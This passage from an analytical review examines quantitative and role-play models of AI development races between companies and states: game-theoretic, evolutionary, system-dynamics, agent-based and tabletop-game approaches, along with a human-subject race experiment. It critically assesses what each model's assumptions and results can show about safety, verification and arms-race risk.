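| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Lower enmity reduces the chance of disaster in every case. Having fewer teams usually does too, but more teams can be safer when each team knows only its own skill, because then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom wins against many others. For example, if μ is 5 and enmity is 0.5, going from two teams to five reduces the chance of disaster from 3 to 1.3 per cent.

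Surprisingly, ignorance about skills is always safest in this model. Public information is usually less safe than private information, though it can be safer if both μ and enmity are low. When all skills are public, the leader sets its safety at its gap to the runner-up divided by the enmity e. With full enmity, a leader who is 0.3 ahead takes a 70 per cent risk of disaster. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought that ignorance was close to the real situation, because nobody knew how hard AI would be. Companies can now compare released models on public indices, so they have largely lost that protection.

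This seems to contradict Abraham and colleagues, who want the US and China to share information and verify each other's commitments, but two kinds of information are involved. In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams learn how skilled their rivals are and therefore how hard they have to race. In the RAND model, a country needs to know whether its rival is cutting corners so that it can judge whether it can take precautions without falling behind. A variable called "transparency", or the secrecy variable in the invented crisis model, combines the two kinds, so the direction of its effect on risk is unclear. Inspectors in State A's data centres could make the race safer by confirming that its precautions are real, or more dangerous by revealing that State B has almost caught up.

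According to research cited in *The Manhattan Trap*, arms-control treaties are rare because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance often expose military secrets too. The paper argues that a project to build superintelligence would be easier to inspect, since it would need huge data centres that are visible from outside and separate from ordinary uses of AI.

Resources, like information, have no simple effect on risk. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, splitting a fixed pool of resources among more companies shifts it towards speed and increases the danger. Giving every company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether this raises or lowers the risk of disaster depends on whether the market is above or below a critical size. Computing power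 per company is an obvious variable to list, but this result is a reason not to assign it a fixed weight.

### Models in which success spreads by copying

All these models assume that the actors work out their best choices. Evolutionary models assume only that actors copy whoever is doing well. The modeller creates a population of, say, 100 virtual developers with different strategies and lets them race in pairs. Now and then a developer compares its payoff with another's and may switch to the other's strategy. The probability of switching is usually 1/(1 + e^(−βΔ)), where Δ is how much more the other earns, β is the strength of imitation and e is here the mathematical constant 2.718. At β = 0.1, a developer has a 73 per cent chance of adopting a strategy that earns 10 points more. Developers also occasionally switch at random, so no strategy disappears for good.

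*To regulate or not* models three strategies, which are always safe, always unsafe, and conditionally safe. A conditionally safe developer starts safe and then copies the opponent's last move. Unsafe developers are s times as fast as safe ones, with s above 1, but risk losing everything in a disaster. If the race is short, the final prize matters far more than what developers earn along the way, and the outcome depends on two thresholds.

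Both follow from average payoffs per round. Let the prize be worth 1 per round at safe speed, and let r be the chance of disaster for a developer who always skips safety. Two safe developers share the prize and get 1/2 each. Two unsafe developers get s(1 − r)/2 each. When an unsafe developer meets a safe one, the unsafe one gets s(1 − r) and the safe one gets nothing.

Safety is better for the pair if 1/2 exceeds s(1 − r)/2, which means r is above 1 − 1/s. But safety spreads by copying only if it earns more than unsafe development in a population split evenly between the two. In that population, the safe developers' payoffs add up to 1/2 and the unsafe developers' to 3s(1 − r)/2, so r must be above 1 − 1/(3s).

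When unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, the thresholds are 33 and 78 per cent. Above 78 per cent, developers become safe without regulation. Between 33 and 78 per cent, they would be better off being safe but copy one another into being unsafe, so regulation helps. Below 33 per cent, a fast race is worthwhile by the model's measure, and regulation would only slow it down. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) describes follow-up work with the same warning, that punishing every unsafe developer can reduce welfare in some short races.

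In a long race, earnings along the way matter more than the prize. Safe and conditionally safe developers then do well unless both the chance of disaster and the chance of getting caught are low. The opposite problem can arise here, with developers being safer than is good for them. A regulator would need to know which kind of race it faces before acting.

The measure of welfare is questionable because it averages only the racers' payoffs and leaves out everyone else. A 30 per cent chance of disaster therefore counts as acceptable if it comes with a 50 per cent increase in speed. The thresholds stay the same when the racers share the damage from a disaster, but in a short race the loser has almost nothing left to lose. RAND's cost c can leave both countries far worse off than they would have been without a race, whereas the worst result in this model is zero, the same as coming second.

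Copying also requires a population of earlier winners to imitate. It reasonably describes start-ups that watch one another through many product launches, but two superpowers in a single race for AGI have no such population, and a strategy that ends in catastrophe removes the actors who might have learned from it.

### A test with human players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (July 2026) reported how people play such a race. They recruited participants online, paired them at random and told them to act as companies competing for technological supremacy. Language models have since played a very similar game.

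In every round, both players choose Safe or Unsafe. Safe moves a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. If both choose Safe, each earns 1 point for the round, and if both choose Unsafe, each earns 2. If they choose differently, the unsafe player earns 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. From the fifth round on, each round has a 20 per cent chance of being the last, which makes nine rounds on average. The player who is further ahead at the end wins 100 points, and players who tie get 50 each.

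Only a player who wins or ties the race risks a setback. A player who suffers one loses all their points from the race, but it does not affect anyone else's points. The chance of a setback is the share of rounds in which that player chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

For players who never vary their choice, the average payoffs are:

| One player's average points | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
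|---|---|---|---|
| Both always safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both always unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Always unsafe against always safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Always safe against always unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At 60 and 90 per cent, these two strategies form a coordination game like RAND's, in which each is the best reply to itself. At 10 per cent there is no dilemma, because two unsafe players do slightly better than two safe ones.

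The researchers had *preregistered* their main hypotheses, filing them publicly before collecting the data. They expected more caution at a maximum risk of 90 per cent than at 60, and they expected participants' attitudes to risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict unsafe play. The data supported neither hypothesis. Attitudes to risk did not predict unsafe play, and the two groups played almost alike. From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 55.8 per cent of the time in the 60 per cent group and 56.4 per cent in the 90 per cent group. Given the spread of the results, a true difference of more than about six or seven percentage points in either direction is unlikely.

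Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10 per cent group after the first results surprised them. Its members chose Unsafe more often, 64 per cent of the time, although one caption in the paper states the reverse. The difference is statistically significant in a simple comparison, but the groups also differed in other ways. South Africans made up 69 per cent of the 10 per cent group, 23 per cent of the 60 per cent group and 43 per cent of the 90 per cent group. In regressions that control for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, neither higher-risk group differs significantly from the 10 per cent group.

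### What predicted unsafe choices

The researchers then looked for other patterns. Such exploratory results are weaker evidence than a successful preregistered test, because with enough candidate variables some pattern will usually appear by chance. The regressions cover 2,888 decisions by 338 participants in 172 pairs.

The best predictor was the opponent's last move, though the size of its effect depends on the statistical model. In a regression with simple additive effects, an unsafe move by the opponent multiplied the odds of an unsafe reply by 2.4, which would raise a 50 per cent chance to 70 per cent. In the preregistered type of regression, which allows each pair to have its own general tendency towards unsafe play, it multiplied the odds by only 1.3 and narrowly missed the usual standard of significance. The strongest predictor in that model was the participant's own last move, and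 people who had just played Unsafe were less likely to do so again. In the main regressions, a participant's own last move had no clear effect.

The effect of race position is also less simple than the paper's title suggests, because it depends on the players' previous moves. If both players had just played Safe, each extra step of lead reduced the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter, though this was significant only when the regression also included the participant's first move. If the participant had just played Unsafe against a safe opponent, the same coefficients imply that each extra step of lead raised the odds by about a fifth. Cautious players therefore seem to take more risks when they fall behind, while reckless players tend to keep taking risks when they are ahead. This is only an association, because players get ahead partly by having played Unsafe earlier.

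All these variables together explain little of the variation between individual choices. Most of what people did from round to round remains unpredictable.

The experiment also tests evolutionary models, and the result is unfavourable. Fernández Domingos and Han built one with four strategies, adding a player who starts unsafe and then copies the opponent. With strong imitation (β = 2), it predicts that unsafe play almost disappears at a maximum risk of 90 per cent, but people chose Unsafe more than half the time at that risk. The model comes close to the data only with very weak imitation (β = 0.01), at which a player has just a 62 per cent chance of adopting a strategy that earns 50 points more. The model has little room to fail, because it has two adjustable settings and only three groups to match.

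### Consequences for a variable list

The experiment's most useful suggestion is that a variable list should include the rival's last observed action and which actor is behind. The closeness variable in the invented crisis model has the same value for the leader and the follower, so it cannot represent a follower who takes more risks. A scenario that fixes every value at the start also cannot show one reckless move leading to another. Representing either effect requires a model with rounds, in which the actors' choices change the values.

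The null results are harder to use. It would be a mistake to give the size of the risk a weight of zero, because the 60 and 90 per cent groups were on the same side of the thresholds in the game between constant strategies, and a theorist could have expected similar behaviour in both. Attitude to risk is also worth testing again, since a single choice between gambles worth at most £1.40 may be a poor predictor of how somebody behaves in a race, and an even poorer predictor of how a president would behave.

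These pairs differ greatly from states. The race prize was worth £2. A participant who won and then suffered a setback lost perhaps £2.40, but kept a fixed payment of £2 for taking part. Everybody knew the payoffs and saw every move, whereas governments have to guess both. The participants, whose average age was 28, were strangers who could not talk, sign an agreement or ask an ally for help, and they finished in about 20 minutes. A state's decision passes through ministries, intelligence services and leaders who may lose office over it, which might make the decision more careful than an individual's or might only slow it down.

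Larger prizes would address only part of this. Han and colleagues list the connection between short experiments and long-run dynamics among the field's open questions. The most serious difference from a real race may be that a careless winner in the experiment harmed only themselves, and coming second carried no risk. When the maximum risk is 90 per cent, the best strategy in the four-strategy model involves staying half a step behind an unsafe opponent, so that the opponent takes all the risk. A country cannot escape a shared catastrophe by coming second. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that they studied only private risk, so their results cannot show how people would respond to the shared harm that the RAND model depends on.

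## Models that run feedback loops through time

Modellers usually build models from stocks, flows, delays and feedback loops when they want variables to change during a run, as the players' positions did in Fernández Domingos and Han's race.

A *stock* is a quantity that builds up or runs down, such as the AI chips in State A's data centres. *Flows* add to it or take away from it. Suppose State A has 100,000 chips, receives 5,000 a month and scraps 2,000, so the stock grows by 3,000 a month. If export controls halve the deliveries, the stock still grows by 500 a month. A *delay* is the time between a cause and its effect. If State A orders 5,000 chips a month and each order takes a year to arrive, 60,000 chips are on their way at any moment, and deliveries continue for a year after the last order.

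A *feedback loop* runs from a stock back to its own flows. More chips bring in more AI revenue, which pays for more chips. This is a reinforcing loop, because growth causes further growth. More chips also use up spare electricity, which creates a balancing loop by slowing further installation. Loops can form without anyone planning them, as in the stock-market "flash crash" of 2010, which *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) attributes to trading programs reacting to one another.

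Modellers call this approach *system dynamics*. It started as a tool for controlling inventories, and one of its best-known products is *The Limits to Growth*, a study of population and resources, according to *Design and Analysis of an Extreme-Scale, High-Performance, and Modular Agent-Based Simulation Platform* (2025).

### A map of AI sovereignty

*AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) applies system dynamics to competition between states. It defines AI sovereignty as how far a nation independently controls its AI technologies, and measures it partly by the share of the country's computing power that comes from domestic sources. A country that rents half its computing power abroad would score 50 per cent on this measure.

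The model has three levels. The lowest is the AI cabinet, a metal housing with room for 32 accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run AI. Clancy and Naugle chose the cabinet because its dimensions will probably stay the same while its contents change. Cabinets make up data centres, and data centres make up the national total. Clancy and Naugle estimate that Project Rainier, the data centre that Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana, has the equivalent of 14,736 cabinets and draws 856 megawatts.

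Growth at the national level requires accelerators, electricity, water, skilled workers and data. A state can produce more of each or get some of them from abroad, for instance by recruiting foreign engineers. Its adversary can try to take them away by bombing a data centre, hacking a power station, cutting off the supply of chips or stirring up local opposition to a new reservoir. The model is symmetrical, so each side can do this to the other. If a state also responds to its adversary's AI power by investing more, the two can end up in an arms race.

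At least one of these attacks has already happened. On 1 March 2026 Iran targeted two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from a drone damaged a third in Bahrain. That justifies including the arrow from the adversary to data centres, though a few strikes are weak evidence of how much a whole campaign would slow a superpower down.

### Growth and underinvestment

Each input has the same loop, which system dynamics modellers call *growth and underinvestment*. For electricity it works as follows:

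1. AI grows, and data centres need more electricity.
2. Demand exceeds what the grid can supply.
3. The shortage prompts the state to invest in power stations.
4. The new power stations start working after a delay.
5. If they come in time, AI grows again until the next shortage. If they come too late, the shortage drives demand away and growth stops.

Suppose State A has 10 gigawatts of electricity for AI, uses 8, and would use 25 per cent more every year. It reaches the limit after one year. In the second year companies want 12.5 gigawatts, so the state orders another 2.5, which take three years to build. By then companies would have wanted 24.4 gigawatts, but some may have moved their projects abroad while they waited. If demand at home falls back to 10 gigawatts, the shortage disappears from the statistics and the state may see no reason to keep building power stations. If it stops, the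 temporary limit becomes permanent.

The delays differ between inputs, so Clancy and Naugle expect strength in one input to be of limited use. A state with plenty of accelerators may still lack the water or electricity to run them. An adversary would presumably attack whichever input takes longest to replace.

### What the arrows still need

Clancy and Naugle drew a *causal loop diagram*, in which arrows show which variables raise or lower others, but left the simulation to future work. They also sketched curves of how they expect AI capability to develop: fast growth while resources are plentiful, slower growth near the domestic limits, some relief from foreign sources, and finally a plateau. These S-shaped curves are hypotheses, not calculated results, and the same loops could produce a boom and a crash if the delays were long enough.

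Before a computer can run the diagram, every arrow needs a sign, a size, a delay and a source of data. Some arrows are much closer to this than others:

| Arrow | Sign | Size | Delay | Source of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From AI cabinets to water use | Positive | 0.61 litres per kilowatt-hour | Almost none | A survey of American data centres |
| From spending on training to skilled workers | Positive | Unknown | Years | Rough proxies, such as job advertisements and conference attendance |
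| From the adversary's AI power to a state's own investment | Positive if the state competes, negative if it settles for an ally's AI | Unknown | Unknown | Budgets, which are partly secret |

The paper's supplement gives values for many of the physical arrows but not for the political ones, which determine whether there is an arms race. Clancy and Naugle tested part of the physical side by calculating how long various AI models should have taken to train. Their results were between 0.69 and 1.76 times the reported durations, with an average of 1.05. This is decent support for the arithmetic of computing power, but it doesn't test any of the feedback loops.

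Even the physical numbers are very uncertain. For the yearly growth in the computing power needed to train a model, the supplement gives a factor of 1.35 from one method and 2.4 to 3.0 from another. Over five years, the first means 4.5 times as much computing power and the second means 80 to 243 times as much. The supplement counts five leading models as a new "generation" of AI and describes that number as arbitrary. It also lists Project Rainier's water use as 458,110 litres without a unit of time. The calculation behind it gives litres per hour, so anyone who entered the figure as litres per day would underestimate water use by a factor of 24.

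Another difficulty is that the arrows between variables stay the same throughout a run. *Evolutionary Systems Thinking* (2026) points out that a process can generate new structures that change the flows. AI that designed its own chips might do this, but a model would capture the effect only if the modeller had drawn that arrow in advance.

### Richardson's arms race

A much smaller model shows how loops behave once they run. The British meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson described an arms race with two equations, in which x and y are the arms levels of two states:

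dx/dt = ay − mx + g

dy/dt = bx − ny + h

The left sides are the rates at which the two levels change. The weights a and b measure how strongly each state reacts to the other's arms. PRIO's *Lewis F Richardson* calls this the threat and contrasts it with the burden of a state's own arms, which m and n represent. The parameters g and h represent grievances or ambitions that make a state arm even against an unarmed rival. Unlike players in a game model, the states in these equations react without making choices.

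The arms race levels off if mn is greater than ab, meaning that the burdens outweigh the threats. Suppose the two states are identical, with m = n = 0.6 and g = h = 1. Each state's arms then settle at g/(m − a), which is 10 if a and b are 0.5 and 20 if they are 0.55. If a and b are 0.65, both states arm without limit.

An error of 10 per cent in the reaction weights therefore doubles the final level of arms, and an error of 30 per cent removes the limit on their growth. In the crisis model, raising the weight on closeness by 10 per cent would have moved the chance of a crisis only from 25.6 to 26.8 per cent. Richardson's model is much more sensitive because its result depends on the small difference between m and a, and a modest error in either can halve that difference or reverse its sign.

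It would help if the early years of a race revealed which case applied, but they hardly do. If both states start with no arms, their levels develop like this:

| Years since the start | a = b = 0.5 | a = b = 0.55 | a = b = 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 5.7 |
| 10 | 6.3 | 7.9 | 13.0 |
| 20 | 8.6 | 12.6 | 34.4 |
| 40 | 9.8 | 17.3 | 127.8 |

The three races look the same after one year. After five years, they could be told apart with perfect data, but published estimates of America's lead in AI differ by more than the levels in these races do. Advice given once the difference is obvious would come late.

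With a and b at 0.65 and goodwill instead of grievances (g = h = −1), the outcome also depends on the starting point. The two states disarm if both start below 20 and race if both start above it. A modeller could run the same equations with the same weights and get either disarmament or an arms race, depending on the estimate of the states' current levels.

It is also unclear what x should be in a race for AI. It could be spending, chips or the capability of the best model. Smith, in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, sees this vagueness as a strength because the equations fit many situations, and as a weakness because nobody can estimate or test them without first deciding what they refer to. PRIO reports, from Smith's review, some evidence that models of this type describe military spending by India and Pakistan well. AI may differ because data centres, unlike battleships,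 can earn money, which would make m smaller. If m fell from 0.6 to 0.5 for both states while a and b stayed at 0.5, the race would no longer have a resting level.

### A running model of a pause

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, assigns a number to every causal link in a small two-country model. Each country has a stock of AI capability and a stock of safety knowledge, and computing power doubles every six months. Better AI speeds up research on still better AI, which is a reinforcing loop. The follower also learns from the leader, which closes 10.6 per cent of the capability gap each month. This is a balancing loop, and it weakens as the gap shrinks because there is less left to copy.

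Suppose the leader stops while the follower, six months behind, carries on. If the follower's own research advances at a constant speed r, the gap is G and copying closes a share δ of it per month, the follower catches up after

T = ln(1 + δG/r) / δ

In the full model, where research accelerates, this takes 12 months, twice the original six-month lead. But both figures are inputs from the AI Futures Project, and Gan chose the follower's research speed and rate of copying to match them. Those choices imply that copying supplies 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress, a share nobody has measured. With the constant-speed formula, a four-month lead would imply 94 per cent and an eight-month lead 58 per cent.

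Gan then models a pause in which neither country improves its AI, so the gap stays the same, but both keep installing chips. If the follower starts cheating a year into the pause, it needs only 8.6 months to catch up, and after two years only 5.7. Inspectors who take ten months to discover a secret project would be in time if it began at the start of the pause, but too late if it began a year in. This result goes beyond the inputs and should hold in any model where the follower's computing power keeps growing while the gap stays the same. By the same logic, an agreement that also froze computing power would stop the catch-up time from shrinking.

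The date at which the agreement fails is far less certain. In Gan's main example, countries stop finding it worthwhile to pay for enough monitoring after 18.9 months. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement can last until month 31.8, and if it costs twice as much, the agreement never starts. If computing power doubles every three months instead of six, the limit is 10.9 months. These dates also depend on how much each government values survival and control, and Gan acknowledges that there is no evidence for setting either number.

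The model's results depend even more on when the danger is assumed to end. By default, the danger from both countries ends when the first completes its development, perhaps because the winner can then protect everyone. Under this assumption, a mutual pause of 24 months reduces the chance of a catastrophe to 7 per cent. If the second country's programme remains dangerous until it finishes too, the chance with the same pause is 79 per cent.

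The same assumption affects what looks like the model's most surprising result. A cap on monthly risk that binds only the leader reduces the danger from the leader's own AI from 75 to 65 per cent, but raises the total danger, including that from a racing follower, from 80 to 97 per cent. The total rises because the leader slows down late in the race, which gives the follower time to catch up when AI is already very powerful. Without a follower in the model, the cap would have looked beneficial. But if the follower's programme stays dangerous until it finishes, the total is 99 per cent with or without the cap.

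Gan's model lacks Richardson's main loop, since one country's chip purchases don't lead the other to buy more. Gan lists this among the model's limitations.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, combine stocks with strategic choices. Two companies build up capability at speeds they can change at any moment, while safety research advances steadily. A disaster becomes possible once the leading company is ahead of safety. They solve this game mathematically instead of simulating it. If the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium of the type they mainly study. At intermediate risk both racing and restraint are possible, and at high risk only restraint is. Here too a delay does harm, because restraint is harder to sustain if companies can hide new capabilities for a while.

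### Random draws and separate actors

Richardson's equations give the same result every time. If some inputs are uncertain or chance affects events, modellers can use a *Monte Carlo simulation*, running the model many times with different random draws and counting the outcomes. If an outcome occurs in 7 of 10 runs, its true frequency in the model could still be anywhere from about 35 to 93 per cent. With 10,000 runs, the uncertainty shrinks to about one percentage point either way. More runs estimate the model's frequencies more accurately but don't correct errors in its formulas.

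Many models of this kind are also agent-based, meaning that each actor has its own program. This is useful when the actors differ, because system dynamics usually works with totals. For example, the simulated market in *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics* (2026) contains different kinds of users and AI systems, and market shares change as they interact.

*A Game-Theoretic Model of Global AI Development Race* (2024), a preprint with its full code, uses both techniques. Five countries each have a level of development and a level of investment. Every month, a country's development normally grows by

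10% × its market share + 5% × its investment level

Investment starts between 0.3 and 0.6 and can rise to 2. It changes by a random amount each month, and countries with small market shares tend to raise it fastest. A country "dominates" when its returns reach a billion. In ten runs the US dominated ten times, China nine times, Germany seven times, and India and Russia never. The preprint draws several conclusions from this, but the code suggests other explanations:

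| Conclusion in the preprint | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| The US has a slight edge over China | Chance, since the two have identical starting values and rules |
| Germany is a strong contender | Its starting level of 0.8, against 1.0 for the US and China |
| India and Russia cannot catch up | Their starting levels of 0.7 and 0.6, and the length of the run |
| Countries may drop out of the race | Nothing, because the code never lets it happen |

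A country can drop out only if it makes a loss. Its returns are 10,000 × p × e^(1−q) and its costs are 10 × p × e^q, where p is development and q is investment. The ratio of returns to costs is 1,000 × e^(1−2q), which is still about 50 at the highest permitted investment. Every country therefore earns at least about 50 times what it spends until it dominates, whatever the random draws. The formula also makes returns fall as investment rises, contrary to the accompanying description.

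The length of the run decides how many countries dominate. According to comments in the code, it went up from 60 to 120 months, and several growth constants went up as well. Even with the higher constants, no country could reach a billion within 60 months. After 120 months India and Russia are still growing by at least about 10 per cent a month, so they would probably dominate too if the program ran for another two years. (The discussion in the preprint describes the results as covering the next five years, which is half of what the code simulates.)

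The runs show how much luck matters in the model, which is hard to see from the formulas. In the fourth run, China started level with the US but finished last, behind Russia. Under these rules, small random differences in investment can push two identical countries far apart. The runs can't show whether luck matters as much for real countries, because the size of the random changes is itself an assumption.

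*Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (Qian and Liu, 2025) simulates only China and the US and takes more of its numbers from data. It concludes that China could narrow the gap in economic output and possibly overtake the US if AI becomes an independent producer. The full title describes the simulation as multi-agent, but each country's output is calculated without any input from the other, so faster growth in China would not change the projection for the US.

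China's catching up with America is also largely an input. Qian and Liu fix the efficiency of American AI at 688 throughout the simulation. China's efficiency rises towards the same figure along a curve based on how far Chinese models trailed American ones in tests at the end of 2023 and 2024. So the simulation can show what catching up would be worth to China's economy, but not whether China will catch up.

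Qian and Liu obtained the 688 by calculating how much the US would have produced in 2019 with the efficiency of 2010, and attributing the rest of its output to AI. This counts nine years of improvements in management, education and ordinary software as the work of 100 million AI agents, even though ChatGPT was not released until 2022.

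## Games in which people play the actors

In the models described so far, the modeller decided in advance what each actor could do. Even the people in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment could choose only between Safe and Unsafe. In a role-play exercise, players can try anything they think of, and a *facilitator* rules on what happens. Armies have trained officers this way since the late 18th century. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) recommends the method for problems where several parties' decisions interact and nobody can list all the options beforehand.

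A short decision game takes an hour or two, while a full war game can last a week and take months to plan. Intelligence Rising is a *tabletop exercise*, which falls between the two. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, by Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin, James Fox and Alexander Saeri, describes what happened in 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024. A session takes about four hours, according to the *Intelligence Rising* page of CSER, the Cambridge research centre where Avin conceived the game. Each turn represents two years, and a game often covers 10 to 14 years, or five to seven turns.

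### How a turn works

The 2020 version had eight roles: a president and a defence minister for both the US and China, and a chief executive and head of AI research for both Alphabet and Tencent. Later versions gave each team its own conditions for winning and added conditions under which everybody loses. The facilitator keeps a score of each team's soft power (influence), hard power (military strength), cyber power and budget. A turn goes as follows:

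1. The teams negotiate.
2. Each team chooses up to two policy actions, such as a treaty, a tax or a cyberattack, and divides its research capacity among AI projects. It can keep any of this secret.
3. All the teams commit to their choices before learning what the others have chosen.
4. The facilitator works out the results together, often with dice, and describes the new state of the world. Teams learn the results of their secret actions privately.

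A *technology tree* determines what research can produce, because teams must finish earlier technologies before starting on later ones. The online version has two branches, one for language and models of the world and one for learning by trial and error. The top of the tree is radically transformative AI, which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

In the 2020 version, a team rolled one die for each unit of AI talent it had assigned to a project. If one six were enough for success, three units would give a 42 per cent chance and six units 67 per cent, so doubling the talent would less than double the chance of success.

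Suppose Alphabet offers to develop weapons for the US government in exchange for lighter regulation, and both teams spend a policy action on the deal. China secretly spends a policy action to hack Alphabet. The facilitator compares the two sides' cyber power, rolls a die and tells China it now has Alphabet's research. Alphabet may not find out until Tencent announces a similar system two turns later. A game-theoretic model could include this theft only if the modeller had thought of it and put a number on the payoff.

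If a team deploys radically transformative AI, a final roll usually decides whether the system is safe. After the game, the facilitator reveals what was secret and the players discuss what surprised them.

### Races and broken agreements

When all research was public, the companies almost always ended up racing each other. In most games the governments also competed through their companies, with subsidies, contracts or partnerships. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader from finishing. Amadori and colleagues derived the same outcome from the assumption that a lead in AI decides everything. Many players had a similar reason to attack, because they expected the winner's values to prevail permanently.

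Most strikingly, no team ever delayed deploying radically transformative AI because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitator offered that choice in almost every game. Many of the players already worried about AI safety, which might have made them more cautious than real executives. On the other hand, waiting is a dull way to end a four-hour game, and a bad roll has no real consequences. Some players did agree to pause earlier, before anyone had reached the most advanced systems, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that this often prevented a catastrophe.

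Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the technology jointly. In those games, the facilitator could ask each party in secret whether it would comply, and usually at least one did not. This can happen even when most parties are honest. If each of four parties had a 20 per cent chance of cheating, at least one would cheat 59 per cent of the time.

The time limit may also have encouraged cheating. In RAND's repeated game, a known final round removes the reason for restraint. Players in a four-hour session know roughly when the last turn is coming, while governments negotiating over AI have no such date. The facilitators found that agreements drafted in a hurry near the end tended to fail, and that the best results came from trust built over years of game time, followed by a treaty with strict verification.

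### Theft and sudden crises

Theft of AI systems or research secrets was among the most common events in the games. Early on, teams used cyber power mainly to spy. Later it often decided the outcome, because one bloc frequently led in AI research while the other led in cyber power. A theft in the final turn could give both sides the most advanced AI and undo years of careful planning.

This is a good argument for keeping cybersecurity on a variable list, although CFG dropped it. Players in the game also neglect security and regret it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues add that building up cyber power can be more destabilising than building up armies, because rivals can see the armies.

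Other crises came from elections, breakthroughs introduced by the facilitator, and fighting over Taiwan. In around a third of the most recent games, China invaded Taiwan to seize its chip factories, which slowed AI development but didn't stop it. The facilitators also track global stability on a ten-point scale. In their example, it starts at 7 and falls to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn, mostly because of unaddressed harm from AI products and hostile acts between the US and China.

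### What the designers put in

Several of these patterns follow at least partly from the rules:

| Pattern in the games | Rule or setting that favours it |
|---|---|
| Companies outpace governments | The designers let companies race ahead unless governments act early |
| China nationalises its AI companies more easily than the US | An American attempt has to pass extra checks, which stand for opposition in Congress or the courts |
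| Elections disrupt American strategy | The US holds an election every two turns, decided by a die and the circumstances, while China holds none |
| The game ends badly when several teams deploy advanced AI | Each team rolls separately for safety, and one unsafe system is enough to spoil the ending |
| Taiwan matters but does not decide the race | Nobody plays Taiwan, and the games assumed that new chip factories in Arizona would open in 2026 or 2027 |

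The safety rule has a large effect. If each system has an independent 80 per cent chance of being safe, the world survives one deployment 80 per cent of the time, two deployments 64 per cent and three 51 per cent. But companies often use similar methods, so their systems might well be safe or unsafe together. If they always were, the chance of survival would stay at 80 per cent however many teams deployed.

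None of these rules is unreasonable; American courts, for example, can block a nationalisation. But a game with such a rule can't provide independent evidence that nationalisation is harder in the US.

The choice of teams has a similar problem. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that in early, less structured games, actors without advanced AI research or the power to regulate it could do little and rarely changed the outcome. This supports leaving out middle powers, but the facilitator in those games decided whether a middle power's move worked. A facilitator who thought middle powers were weak would have tended to make rulings that confirmed that belief.

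Some omissions became obvious later. The companies in the game were large ones such as Alphabet and Microsoft, but the four researchers acknowledge that smaller start-ups were producing the best systems. No team played Anthropic, for example.

In 2019 the designers deliberately made AI advance faster in the game than they expected it to in reality, partly to shake players' assumptions and partly so that world politics would still look familiar when advanced AI arrived. By 2024 they thought the exaggerated pace had been more accurate than their own forecasts. This counts only slightly in favour of the technology tree, because they had chosen the pace for its effect on players and not as a prediction.

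### What kind of evidence the games provide

The patterns are the recollections of three facilitators, Avin, Fox and Gruetzemacher, who also designed the game and helped write the paper. They had filled in a report form for only 17 of the 43 games. Each listed their observations separately, and Saeri, who had not run any of the games, then led a session in which the three grouped and labelled the observations. This makes it harder for one person's impressions to dominate. But the three had been exchanging lessons for years, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among strangers would be. The paper describes most of the patterns with words like "often" and "usually" instead of counts.

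The players were not a random sample. In at least 39 games, some players worked in AI development or governance or were training to. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI risk is common. Most of the games with a known location were in the UK or the US, and none was in China. When Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that China's government acts more consistently than America's, they are describing how mostly Western players imagine Xi Jinping's government. They also observe that even American players had trouble switching from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other.

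Nobody has repeated a game under controlled conditions either. The facilitators sometimes ruled differently on the same kind of action, such as nationalising a company, and the players changed every time. Suppose secret research raised the share of games that end in war from 50 to 70 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this, researchers would need about 93 games with secrecy and 93 without. At the pace of the first 43, that would take around 17 years. (Language models could play that many games in far less time, if they behaved enough like people.)

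The four researchers are open about most of this, listing the small number of facilitators, their similar backgrounds and their influence on the story. They would like other teams to develop games for comparison. The facilitators also say that running the games made them more worried about a war over AI, and more willing to accept a Chinese victory if a treaty protected the independence of Western states. Because their views shape the rulings and the resulting games shape their views, it is hard to tell how much they learned about the world rather than about their own assumptions.

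### What players reveal

The case for games is much stronger when the aim is to find out what a model has left out. In 2020 Avin and colleagues noted that some players ignored the prepared list of products and invented their own, or founded new organisations. Later a participant asked for separate rules on computing power, and the designers added them. Players on the Chinese government and company teams often sat and planned together, although nobody had told them to. A modeller could use this to decide whether to represent China as one actor or two, after checking whether real Chinese companies work as closely with their government.

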